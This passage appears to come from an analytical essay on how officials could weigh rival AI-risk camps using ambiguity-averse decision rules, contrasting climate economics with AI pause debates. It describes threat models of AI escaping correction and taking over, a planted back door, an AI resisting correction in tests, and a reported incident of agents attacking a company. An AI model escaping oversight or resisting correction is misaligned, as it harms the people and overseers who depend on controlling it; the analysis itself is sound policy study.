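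The camp's argument about jobs differs from its argument about deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explain that slow adoption protects workers because employers have to reorganise before they can replace anyone. It does not protect against terrorists, who don't have to reorganise first. Safety from attack depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about jobs and rejects the one about safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this combination is coherent. An official who treats the camp as a single prior therefore links two sets of beliefs that people can hold separately.

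### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The third camp fears what people will do with AI that works as intended. Amadori and colleagues describe one version as the dominance doctrine. In this version, the first country or company to automate AI research keeps extending its lead over competitors. It uses this lead to build weapons and defences that could easily disable any opponent, and it remains dominant permanently. A small group could use the same means to seize power in their own country, for example if an engineer had planted a back door in the system.

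Other versions don't require anyone to have a decisive lead. For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a biological weapon. *alignment is not all you need*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an economic version in which AI generates all the wealth, so ordinary people have no leverage to make others treat them well.

The dominance doctrine requires operators to keep control of a superintelligence, and the loss-of-control camp expects them to fail. Solving the alignment problem would remove most of the danger in the loss-of-control account, but under the dominance doctrine it would give a would-be dictator a dependable weapon.

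| | Loss of control | Normal technology | Misuse and concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's own goals | They drive the catastrophe | They cause faults that people can contain | Very small, since the AI obeys its user |
| Effect of automating AI research | Progress speeds up sharply | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory remain | The leader's advantage grows (an attacker does not need this) |
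| Who ends up with the power | AI systems | People and institutions | A state, a small group or an attacker |

Individual experts do not fit neatly into these columns. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in describing all three of their doctrines. Under the third, the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and markets in place. Amadori and colleagues also list his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, 10 to 25 per cent, and note that it includes deliberate misuse. Such an estimate combines several causal accounts in proportions that only the person who made it knows, so an official can't use it as the prior of any one camp.

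### Evidence from a survey

These descriptions come from people who write about AI risk for a living, and ordinary AI researchers may not think in camps at all. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, using a language model to help extract the objections.

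Respondents who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as controllable tool" or "AI as uncontrollable agent". If so, the disagreement is structural, because one group's account includes a variable, the AI's own goals, that the other's leaves out.

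The survey is weaker evidence for two separate worldviews than it first appears. Field identified them from a network that linked two answers whenever their correlation was at least 0.25. The same pattern could appear if experts differed only in how worried they were, with most of them in the middle. The average response to the statement about tools was in fact 3.06, almost exactly neutral.

The differences between professions also fit the two worldviews imperfectly. Safety researchers and academics were far apart on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, averaging 1.3 and 2.9, but fairly close on whether AIs will develop drives of their own, averaging 3.7 and 3.4. The figures for safety researchers are shaky. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

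Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63 per cent of respondents knew nothing, or only the name, of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew fairly well what scalable oversight was (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI, against 41 per cent of the rest. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, sceptics would have an incomplete version of the worried experts' model, and reading would complete it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their worry may explain their familiarity. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three of which warned of dangers from technology,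 and found no clear effect on their opinions. This is a weak test, because five minutes of reading is unlikely to change most people's worldview.

### Evidence from arguments

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons people give rather than the opinions they hold. It uses transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's argument about AI into premises and a conclusion, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

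The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory. They then searched for the premises behind these contradictions. A disagreement counted as a root if it did not depend on another disagreement between the same two speakers.

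| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, though such premises made up a much smaller share of the arguments. Value judgements accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the arguments. One comparison matched Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail, and says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual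 motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from the failure of a bad one.

This evidence is more informative than Field's, but a causal disagreement is not necessarily structural. Koçak and colleagues count as causal any claim that one thing produces or prevents another, so the category includes both structural disputes about whether a link exists and parametric disputes about how strong it is. The list of mechanisms that the models compiled from the arguments is better evidence of structural disagreement. The pessimists' most common mechanism was a misaligned superintelligence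 whose goals leave no place for humans. Optimists most often argued that there was no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, and some said that AI would lack dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than produced by evolution. The models identified 38 mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other, so dividing the arguments into two camps hides much of their variety. Anyone building a set of priors has to decide how many of the 70 to group together, and data cannot determine that number.

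The sample is limited to people whom one podcaster chose to interview. The method also relies heavily on the models' judgement, and 76 per cent of the arguments included at least one unstated premise that the models had inferred. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later step of classifying the disagreement between two speakers. The models could still have missed a conflict of values that neither speaker mentioned. However, the same method did find more disagreement about values on a different topic, whether AI companions can replace human relationships. A long collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters also suggested that they differed more in their views of how the world works than in their morals.

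In one respect, using rival worldviews as priors may suit AI risk better than climate policy. Experts on AI risk seem to disagree mainly about what is true, whereas climate economists also disagree about values, which are hard to represent as priors.

### When the priors cover different futures

The decision rules still require every prior to be a distribution over the same states. If S is the set of states, the expected utility of a policy under prior m is

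EUₘ(a) = Σₛ πₘ(s) u(c(a, s))

Here s runs over the states in S, πₘ(s) is the probability of state s under prior m, c(a, s) is the consequence of policy a in that state, and u is the utility of that consequence. Only π depends on m, so the rival priors can differ in how likely each state is, but they must share the list of states and the consequences of each policy in each state. In the climate study, the states were the possible values of climate sensitivity, and the consequences came from DICE.

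Suppose an official consults two simplified AI camps. Members of the *goals camp* worry about what AI systems will want. Members of the *defences camp* worry about attackers who use AI systems, and do not think of the systems themselves as wanting anything. The probabilities below are invented, but the two chances of catastrophe are close to the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project.

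| Goals camp | Chance | Defences camp | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has the goals its developers intended | 50% | Defenders prepare before attackers can exploit AI | 98% |
| AI has unintended goals, but people correct it | 30% | Attackers get ahead, but society contains the damage | 1.9% |
| AI has unintended goals and escapes correction | 20% | Attackers get ahead and cause a catastrophe | 0.1% |

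The goals camp gets its 20 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of unintended goals by a 40 per cent chance that an AI with such goals escapes correction. The official could get the defences camp's 0.1 per cent the same way, by lowering only the first chance to 0.25 per cent or only the second to 0.2 per cent, but nobody in the defences camp believes either pair of numbers. So the 0.1 per cent is not a low estimate of the quantity that the goals camp puts at 20 per cent, though she might take it for one.

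The mistake matters when circumstances change. If better training methods halve the chance of unintended goals, the goals camp's figure falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The official's translation of the defences camp's figure would also halve, to 0.05 per cent, but members of the defences camp would expect no change, because the danger they have in mind comes from attackers.

The official could instead combine the two lists. Each of the three states on the left can occur with each of the three on the right, which makes nine states. A prior over nine states needs eight independent numbers, and each camp has supplied only two, so she has to find six more for each. If she accepts any numbers consistent with what the defences camp said, its chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent, because the camp never put a limit on the chance that an AI escapes correction. Under the maxmin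 rule, she would then have to treat these sceptics as if they predicted certain catastrophe. If she assumes that the chance they left out is zero, the figure returns to 0.1 per cent.

Real sceptics do discuss an AI escaping control, but their views can be as hard to enter in a table of states as silence would be. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. The essay uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* writers thought that companies would more likely than not reach it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory,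 because they thought it depended on a system's environment as well as the system itself and would require a long period of learning in the real world. They wrote that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or ceased to be useful.

So one group's account stops applying at the event that matters most to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor could give the event a low probability, but their account would offer little guidance on what happens next. An official who wants to use their view as a complete prior has to take that part from someone else, most likely from the camp Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with.

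They have also warned against combining the two accounts. In their guide, they write that *AI 2027* relies on a "very different" causal understanding of how technology affects society, and that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". This is a good reason not to average the camps. The smooth model keeps them separate, but it still needs each camp to cover the same states.

Another difficulty is that more than one camp can be right. A planet has only one climate sensitivity, so at most one estimate is correct, and it makes sense for the second-order weights on rival estimates to add up to 1. But a misaligned AI and a terrorist with a biological weapon can both exist. Suppose one camp sees a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from loss of control, another sees a 10 per cent chance from misuse, and each ignores the other's danger. With equal weights, the average is 15 per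 cent. If both dangers are real and independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent. The dangers may not be independent, since Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that competition between states is a likely reason for somebody to risk losing control of AI. Weights that add up to 1 are suitable only if each camp first estimates the total risk, including the dangers it does not specialise in.

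### Disagreements about speed

Some disputes about AI resemble the one over climate sensitivity. When the joint essay appeared, its three authors from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. They agree on what would happen but not when. An economist could include their three distributions in a set of priors without the trouble described above. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar kind of forecast in May, writing in *Import AI 455* (Clark 2026) that an AI might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a less advanced model.

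Koçak and colleagues identified seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Four of them depended on a fifth, which was whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. If the two men agreed on that, most of their disagreement about existential risk would disappear.

Other camps disagree about how much the speed of AI progress matters. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that its case for slow social effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". For Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, recursive self-improvement is a *crux*, a question whose answer he expects would change his view of the larger issue. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their original essay because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better design cannot remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely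 to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Still, a single parameter for the speed of technical progress would not capture the disagreement, because a high value leads to upheaval in one account and gradual change in the other.

A structural disagreement can become parametric if someone builds a larger model that can represent both views. In the Asterisk debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time. The researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether more capable systems could instead transfer what they have learned in areas with plentiful data. A model could include a parameter for how well such learning transfers, set low for Narayanan and high for Cotra. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,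 makes a similar addition to models of automated research. Two teams that do the same work produce hardly more knowledge than one, so the benefit of extra AI researchers depends on how well they can divide the work. Trammell calls this a missing parameter in earlier models.

Even Narayanan and Kapoor's two arrows could serve as such a model. The loss-of-control camp would assign a high probability to the arrow from capability to power, while Narayanan and Kapoor would assign it a low one. Much of the disagreement about safety would then be about the size of two numbers, so it would be less structural than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they talk of different causal understandings. However, they have not tried to quantify their probabilities, and the diagram does not cover the case of a dictator whose AI obeys him.

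### Settling for shared outcomes

An official who has no such model could ask the camps for less. She might ignore how each of them divides up the future and ask only about results that all of them recognise, such as the number of deaths, whether humans lose control, and average income. Each camp would give its own probabilities for the possible combinations under each policy. The expected utility becomes

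EUₘ(a) = Σₒ Pₘ(o | a) u(o)

where o is one of the combined outcomes and Pₘ(o | a) is the probability that camp m gives to it if the government adopts policy a. Climate modellers do something similar when they run the same experiment on models with different treatments of clouds and compare only the warming.

With these coarse outcomes, both decision rules work again. In the example, if a catastrophe has a utility of 0 and anything else has a utility of 1, the expected utility without a new policy is 0.8 according to the goals camp and 0.999 according to the defences camp. The official no longer has to guess what the defences camp would say about an AI's goals. She can also ask each camp for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which allows for the possibility that both dangers could be real.

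Agreeing on the outcomes is hard, partly because loss of control is harder to define than deaths. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree. If a small group rules the world with obedient AI, humans have kept control of AI, but most have lost control of their lives. The third camp would call this a catastrophe, yet it would count as a success on a form that recorded only whether AI had escaped human control. Average income has the same weakness, because it could be very high in a world where AI produces everything and most people have no say in how the output is shared. The list therefore needs an entry for who holds power and another for whether people could recover from the outcome. It also needs a utility for each, which brings back some of the questions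 of value that the camps had mostly set aside.

Coarse outcomes such as deaths, loss of control and changes in income also leave out most of the evidence that could distinguish the camps before a catastrophe. They exclude, for example, a company's delay in adopting a new system and a laboratory test in which an AI resists correction, though both are relevant to one account or another. DICE is just as coarse, but it draws on physical models that predict rainfall as well as warming, and scientists can check those predictions.

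The greatest loss is that an economist can no longer calculate a new policy's effect in every state without consulting anyone. That was possible when the policy a appeared only in the formula's consequences, but now it appears in the probabilities. The official knows that the two camps give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.999 if the government does nothing, but she can't work out from those numbers what would happen under a licensing rule, so she has to ask both camps again.

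## When the camps disagree about whether a policy helps

An official who asks three AI camps about a licensing rule may hear that it would prevent a catastrophe, that it would only delay useful products, or that it would make a catastrophe more likely. Climate economists face a milder version of this problem, because the sceptics in van der Ploeg's study see no benefit in cutting emissions but don't think cuts would heat the planet. The decision rules can still be reliable guides to caution when people disagree only about whether a policy is worthwhile. They can become unreliable when some of the people most worried about a catastrophe oppose the policy.

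### How caution shifts the weights

The smooth ambiguity model scores a policy by V(a) = Σₘ pₘ φ(EUₘ(a)). Suppose the government can vary the policy a in small steps. At the best level of a, another small step no longer improves the score, so the slope of V is zero. By the chain rule, this means

Σₘ pₘ φ′(EUₘ(a)) EU′ₘ(a) = 0

where EU′ₘ(a) is the gain in expected utility under prior m from a little more of the policy. Dividing the equation by Σₙ pₙ φ′(EUₙ(a)) turns each factor pₘ φ′(EUₘ(a)) into the adjusted weight p̂ₘ:

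Σₘ p̂ₘ EU′ₘ(a) = 0

Someone indifferent to ambiguity would solve the same equation with the original weights pₘ, because φ′ would be constant and cancel out. Ambiguity aversion therefore affects the choice only through the adjusted weights p̂ₘ.

Suppose a decision-maker gives a gloomy prior a weight of 0.15 and a cheerful one a weight of 0.85, and expected utility is 60 under the gloomy prior and 100 under the cheerful one. If φ(U) = −1/U, its slope is 1/U², so the odds on the gloomy prior rise by a factor of (100/60)², or 2.8, and its adjusted weight is 33 per cent. With the more sharply curved φ(U) = −1/U³, the factor is (100/60)⁴, or 7.7, and the adjusted weight is 58 per cent. She still gives the gloomy prior a 15 per cent chance of being right, but with the second function she chooses as if she thought it more likely than not.

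Gollier and Gierlinger proved that the shift always goes this way. Replacing φ with f(φ), where f is another increasing, concave function, makes a decision-maker more averse to ambiguity. For a given policy, this multiplies each prior's adjusted weight by a factor proportional to f′(φ(EUₘ)), which is larger for priors with lower expected utility.

### When caution favours abatement

The priors that gain weight might support more abatement or less. Millner and colleagues found a condition, their Proposition 2, that determines which. Under every prior, each extra unit of abatement must do less good than the one before. If, at every level of abatement, an extra unit also helps more under priors with lower expected utility, then more ambiguity aversion raises the best level of abatement. If an extra unit instead helps less under those priors, more aversion lowers it.

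The proof follows from the equation for the adjusted weights. At the best level of abatement, the weighted gains from an extra unit sum to zero, so that unit is worthwhile under some priors and wasteful under others. If the priors line up as required, it is worthwhile under the gloomy ones. More aversion moves weight to those priors, which makes the sum positive, so the decision-maker should abate more. On a graph of expected utility against abatement, the condition means that the curves for different priors never cross and draw closer together as abatement increases. An ambiguity-averse decision-maker dislikes the gaps between the curves and abates more to narrow them.

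Their simplest illustration has two models of the climate. In the first, emissions have no effect on it. In the second, they cause either high damage, d_H, or low damage, d_L, and abatement raises the probability π(a) that the damage will be low. Abatement costs Λ(a) in both. If u₀ is the utility of today's climate, the expected utilities are

EU₁ = u₀ − Λ(a)

EU₂ = u₀ − Λ(a) − d_H + π(a)(d_H − d_L)

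The second model has the worse outlook under every policy, and it is the only one in which abatement helps. The condition therefore holds as long as each extra unit of abatement costs more than the last and adds less to π(a). Abatement is pure waste under the first model, but including that model does not change the result, because it also has the better outlook.

The same pattern appears when the choice is only whether to abate. The weights and expected utilities in the table below are invented. Scores under the curved functions are hard to interpret, so the table shows the guaranteed level of utility that would earn each score.

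| Climate case (invented figures) | No abatement | Abatement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-sensitivity prior, weight 0.85 | 100 | 95 | No abatement |
| High-sensitivity prior, weight 0.15 | 60 | 80 | Abatement |
| Plain average | 94 | 92.75 | No abatement |
| φ(U) = −1/U | 90.9 | 92.4 | Abatement |
| φ(U) = −1/U³ | 86.5 | 92.0 | Abatement |
| Maxmin | 60 | 80 | Abatement |

Someone who only averages would not abate, because abatement lowers expected utility under the prior she thinks much more likely. Under every cautious rule in the table she would abate, and the more cautious the rule, the greater the advantage of abatement. Abatement here is like insurance, which usually costs the buyer more than she expects to get back but pays out when she most needs it.

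### When the costs are ambiguous too

In the two-model example, the abatement cost Λ(a) is the same in both models, so it cancels out of the difference between them, but real abatement costs are uncertain. Millner and colleagues expect their finding to hold if the costs are less ambiguous than the benefits, because abatement is then more likely to narrow the spread of expected utilities than to widen it. Earlier work by Dietz and Nicholas Stern gave some support to the assumption that costs are less ambiguous. But Heal and Millner later included future abatement technology and what else the money could have achieved among the many quantities that no single agreed distribution can describe.

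Peixin Liu and colleagues have since tested what happens when both sides are ambiguous. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), TranSpread's summary of their study, reports that they applied the smooth ambiguity model to climate sensitivity, economic damage and the cost-effectiveness of abatement. Without ambiguity, the best policy cut emissions by 51.49 per cent relative to business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity raised the cut to 56.93 per cent when the ambiguity was about climate sensitivity and to 54.11 per cent when it was about damage, but lowered it to 48.79 per cent when it was about the cost of abatement.

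The last figure is consistent with Proposition 2. When the uncertainty is about the cost of abatement, the most pessimistic prior is the one in which abatement is expensive, and an extra unit is least worthwhile under that prior. Ambiguity about sensitivity and ambiguity about damage reinforce each other, whereas ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about costs have opposite effects. Liu adds that a decision-maker who thinks experts have overstated climate change or its damage may cut emissions far less, or not at all.

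Even in climate economics, caution does not always favour the greener option. Flammer, Giroux and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, prove under quite general conditions that ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent known risk does, and they apply the argument to green finance. The public may want more clean energy because the damage from warming is ambiguous, while investors hold back because the returns on clean energy are too. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, ask when and why greater concern about uncertainty leads to more active policy.

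In Liu's results, the opposing effects are only a few percentage points either way, and all three ambiguities concern how much good abatement does for its price. The possible harms of restricting AI are of a different kind, because some people think a restriction could itself cause a catastrophe.

### The same rules with three AI camps

Suppose an official is considering a restriction on AI and gives equal weight to three camps. The loss-of-control camp thinks the restriction would prevent many of the worst outcomes. The normal-technology camp expects a good future either way and thinks the restriction would slightly delay the benefits. The third, a power-and-rivalry camp, is a version of the camp that fears obedient AI in the wrong hands. Its members already worry that a hostile government will dominate the world through AI, and they think the restriction would help that government catch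 up. The figures are again invented.

| AI case (invented figures) | No restriction | Restriction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control camp, weight 1/3 | 60 | 85 | Restriction |
| Normal-technology camp, weight 1/3 | 95 | 90 | No restriction |
| Power-and-rivalry camp, weight 1/3 | 70 | 55 | No restriction |
| Plain average | 75 | 76.7 | Restriction |
| φ(U) = −1/U | 72.3 | 73.1 | Restriction |
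| φ(U) = −1/U³ | 70.1 | 69.3 | No restriction |
| Maxmin | 60 | 55 | No restriction |

An official who averages across the camps would restrict AI, and so would one who is mildly averse to ambiguity. A more averse official would not, so this time greater caution leads to rejecting the policy that its supporters consider cautious.

This happens because the adjusted weights change with the policy. With φ(U) = −1/U³ and no restriction, the loss-of-control camp has 59 per cent of the adjusted weight, so the official is mainly worried about the danger that the restriction would reduce. With the restriction in place, that camp's outlook is much better and the power-and-rivalry camp has 76 per cent, so she is mainly worried about the danger made worse by the restriction. In the climate case, the high-sensitivity prior has the worse outlook under both policies, so this switch can't happen.

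If the official consulted only the first two camps, the AI case would look like the climate case. The camp with the worse outlook expects a gain of 25 from the restriction and the other expects a loss of 5, so more caution could only strengthen the case for restricting. With the third camp included, the expected changes are +25, −15 and −5, ordered from the camp with the worst outlook without a restriction to the camp with the best. They neither fall steadily nor rise steadily, so neither half of Proposition 2 applies.

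Caution may still favour the restriction, because the proposition gives only a sufficient condition for knowing the direction in advance. When the condition fails, the direction is undetermined. Suppose the loss-of-control camp's figure under restriction is 70 instead of 85, and the power-and-rivalry camp's is 61 instead of 55. The same camp still gains, the same two still lose, and the condition still fails. Yet the plain average and −1/U now oppose the restriction, while −1/U³ and maxmin favour it. Millner and colleagues include a climate example in which neither ordering holds. They can still solve it, but the effect of more aversion depends on how the expected benefit of abatement compares with its cost, so they need the figures as well as the ordering.

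The official would also need very precise figures. In the original AI case, the two policies are less than a point apart under both curved functions, and nobody can measure the utility of the human future that finely. The choice of scale matters too, since Millner and colleagues note that any calibration of φ depends on how the economist normalises utility. Adding 100 to all six numbers in the AI case would not change any camp's preference between policies, but φ(U) = −1/U³ would then favour the restriction. Maxmin is unaffected by this change and would still reject the restriction. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares how much worse each policy could prove than its alternative, and it would accept the restriction.

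### Is there really a gloomy camp against restriction?

The reversal depends on people who expect AI to go badly and think restricting it would make things worse. Public arguments in 2026 show that many opponents of a pause in AI development are not optimists. If they all were, the official could treat the matter like climate policy.

In September the US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. He pointed to an incident in July in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the software company Hugging Face. Sanders quoted a description of the agents by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied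 that pausing now "would increase the risk of AI takeover". He said he would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement, were well monitored and able to align their successors. But he thought a global halt would be hard to sustain, and he pointed out that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it, so progress might be even faster once it ended.

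Patel objects to the timing, and the same person can give different answers at different times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment with current models could greatly reduce the risk. An official who had recorded his view of a slowdown in 2023 would now have the wrong sign in her table.

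Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes instead a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume the work as slowly as possible without losing to it.

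Both men want AI to advance more slowly, and Lifland's main objection is that Amodei's measures are too small. His group's model predicts that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that postponing a single large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They disagree more deeply about China. Lifland hopes a pause would show good faith, but China has called American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

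Fear of China can also be a reason to pause. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong. A member of the power-and-rivalry camp who found this convincing would expect such a pause to raise her figure of 70, and the reversal in the table could disappear.

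Another objection concerns enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered a call for a training pause by saying that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, had already argued that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks such worries are badly out of proportion. She considers the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" beside those of too little, and sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Her point about restarting is a strong answer to the fear of losing AI's benefits for good, but a weaker one to the fear of tyranny, since a government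 could keep its surveillance powers after AI development resumed.

Some of these disputes become smaller once people say which pause they mean. In the autumn Scott Alexander criticised what he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that people at a reckless AI company should leave and warn the world. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the alternative Alexander wants to keep open, in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to work on safety, and argues that in practice this is the same plan as openly trying to dominate everyone else. Yet Alexander supports a global pause, and so does one of his sharpest critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that their practical differences are smaller than they may first appear.

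Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that he thinks survives Alexander's objections. One company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not stop too, which limits how much ground it can lose. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing anyone, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

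An official could therefore remove some of the disagreement by asking every camp about the same pause, specifying when it starts, who must stop, how it is enforced and what would allow work to resume. Even people with very different forecasts need not give opposite advice. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil, who puts it at about 20 per cent. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

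She would probably still find pessimists on both sides, because careful wording cannot settle how China would respond or whether a government would give up its enforcement powers. Lifland's projections are unusually specific for this debate, but they are expressed in months of delay, and camps that accepted them all could still disagree about whether the delay would make the world safer.

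## Risk that depends on what is done about it

An official considering a restriction on AI needs two forecasts from each camp, one for a world with the restriction and one for a world without. Millner and colleagues needed only one distribution from each climate study, because cutting emissions does not change the planet's climate sensitivity. Savage's theory of choice requires that what people are uncertain about not depend on what they choose, and forecasts of an AI catastrophe usually don't meet that requirement.

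The expected utility of a policy a under prior m is EUₘ(a) = Σₛ πₘ(s) u(c(a, s)). This formula assumes *act-state independence*, which means that the policy affects the consequence c in each state s but not the state's probability πₘ(s).

*Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the condition with a smoker who wonders whether to quit. She might take the possible lengths of her life as the states. If she enjoys smoking, it beats quitting whether she dies at 60 or at 85, so according to the formula, she should carry on. This is bad advice because smoking makes an early death more likely. Savage would instead take the states to be the ways her body might react to tobacco. These don't depend on whether she smokes, and her lifespan becomes part of the outcome.

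Climate economists do the same. The temperature in 2100 depends on emissions, much as the smoker's lifespan depends on her smoking, so they count it as part of the outcome. They use climate sensitivity as the state because a carbon tax does not change it, although its value is very uncertain. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) notes that values in the literature run from below one degree to over ten.

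The risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is more like the smoker's lifespan, because it depends on what governments require, how carefully laboratories test their systems and how well safety research goes. It is an *endogenous risk*, one whose probability depends on the policy chosen and on how others respond. Yet forecasters often give a single probability of catastrophe, which averages over everything they expect people to do about it.

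### What a single forecast leaves out

Suppose two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent with strong regulation and 30 per cent without it. One thinks governments are as likely as not to regulate, so she reports 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30, or 20 per cent. The other expects regulation with probability 0.9 and reports 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30, or 12 per cent. They agree about the risk with and without regulation, so the 8-point difference comes entirely from their forecasts of what governments will do.

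A planner who sees only the two reports might treat them as rival estimates of the danger and include both in her set of priors. Suppose she assigns a utility of 100 to a future without a catastrophe and 0 to one with a catastrophe, and thinks regulation lowers utility by 5 either way.

| Chance of catastrophe she uses (invented figures) | No regulation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% under both policies | 80 | 75 |
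| 12% under both policies | 88 | 83 |
| 30% without regulation, 10% with it | 70 | 85 |

With either reported number, regulation appears to waste 5 with no benefit, but with the numbers the experts actually believe, it is better by 15. Ambiguity aversion can't correct this mistake, because regulation does worse under both reported priors and so loses under both the smooth model and the maxmin rule.

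Matching reports can mislead her too. A third expert who puts the risk at 12 per cent with or without regulation would report the same number as the expert who is confident that regulation will happen, even though that expert thinks regulation prevents two catastrophes in three.

The planner might hope to work backwards from the report. If q is the expert's probability of regulation, r₁ the risk with it and r₀ the risk without it, the report is

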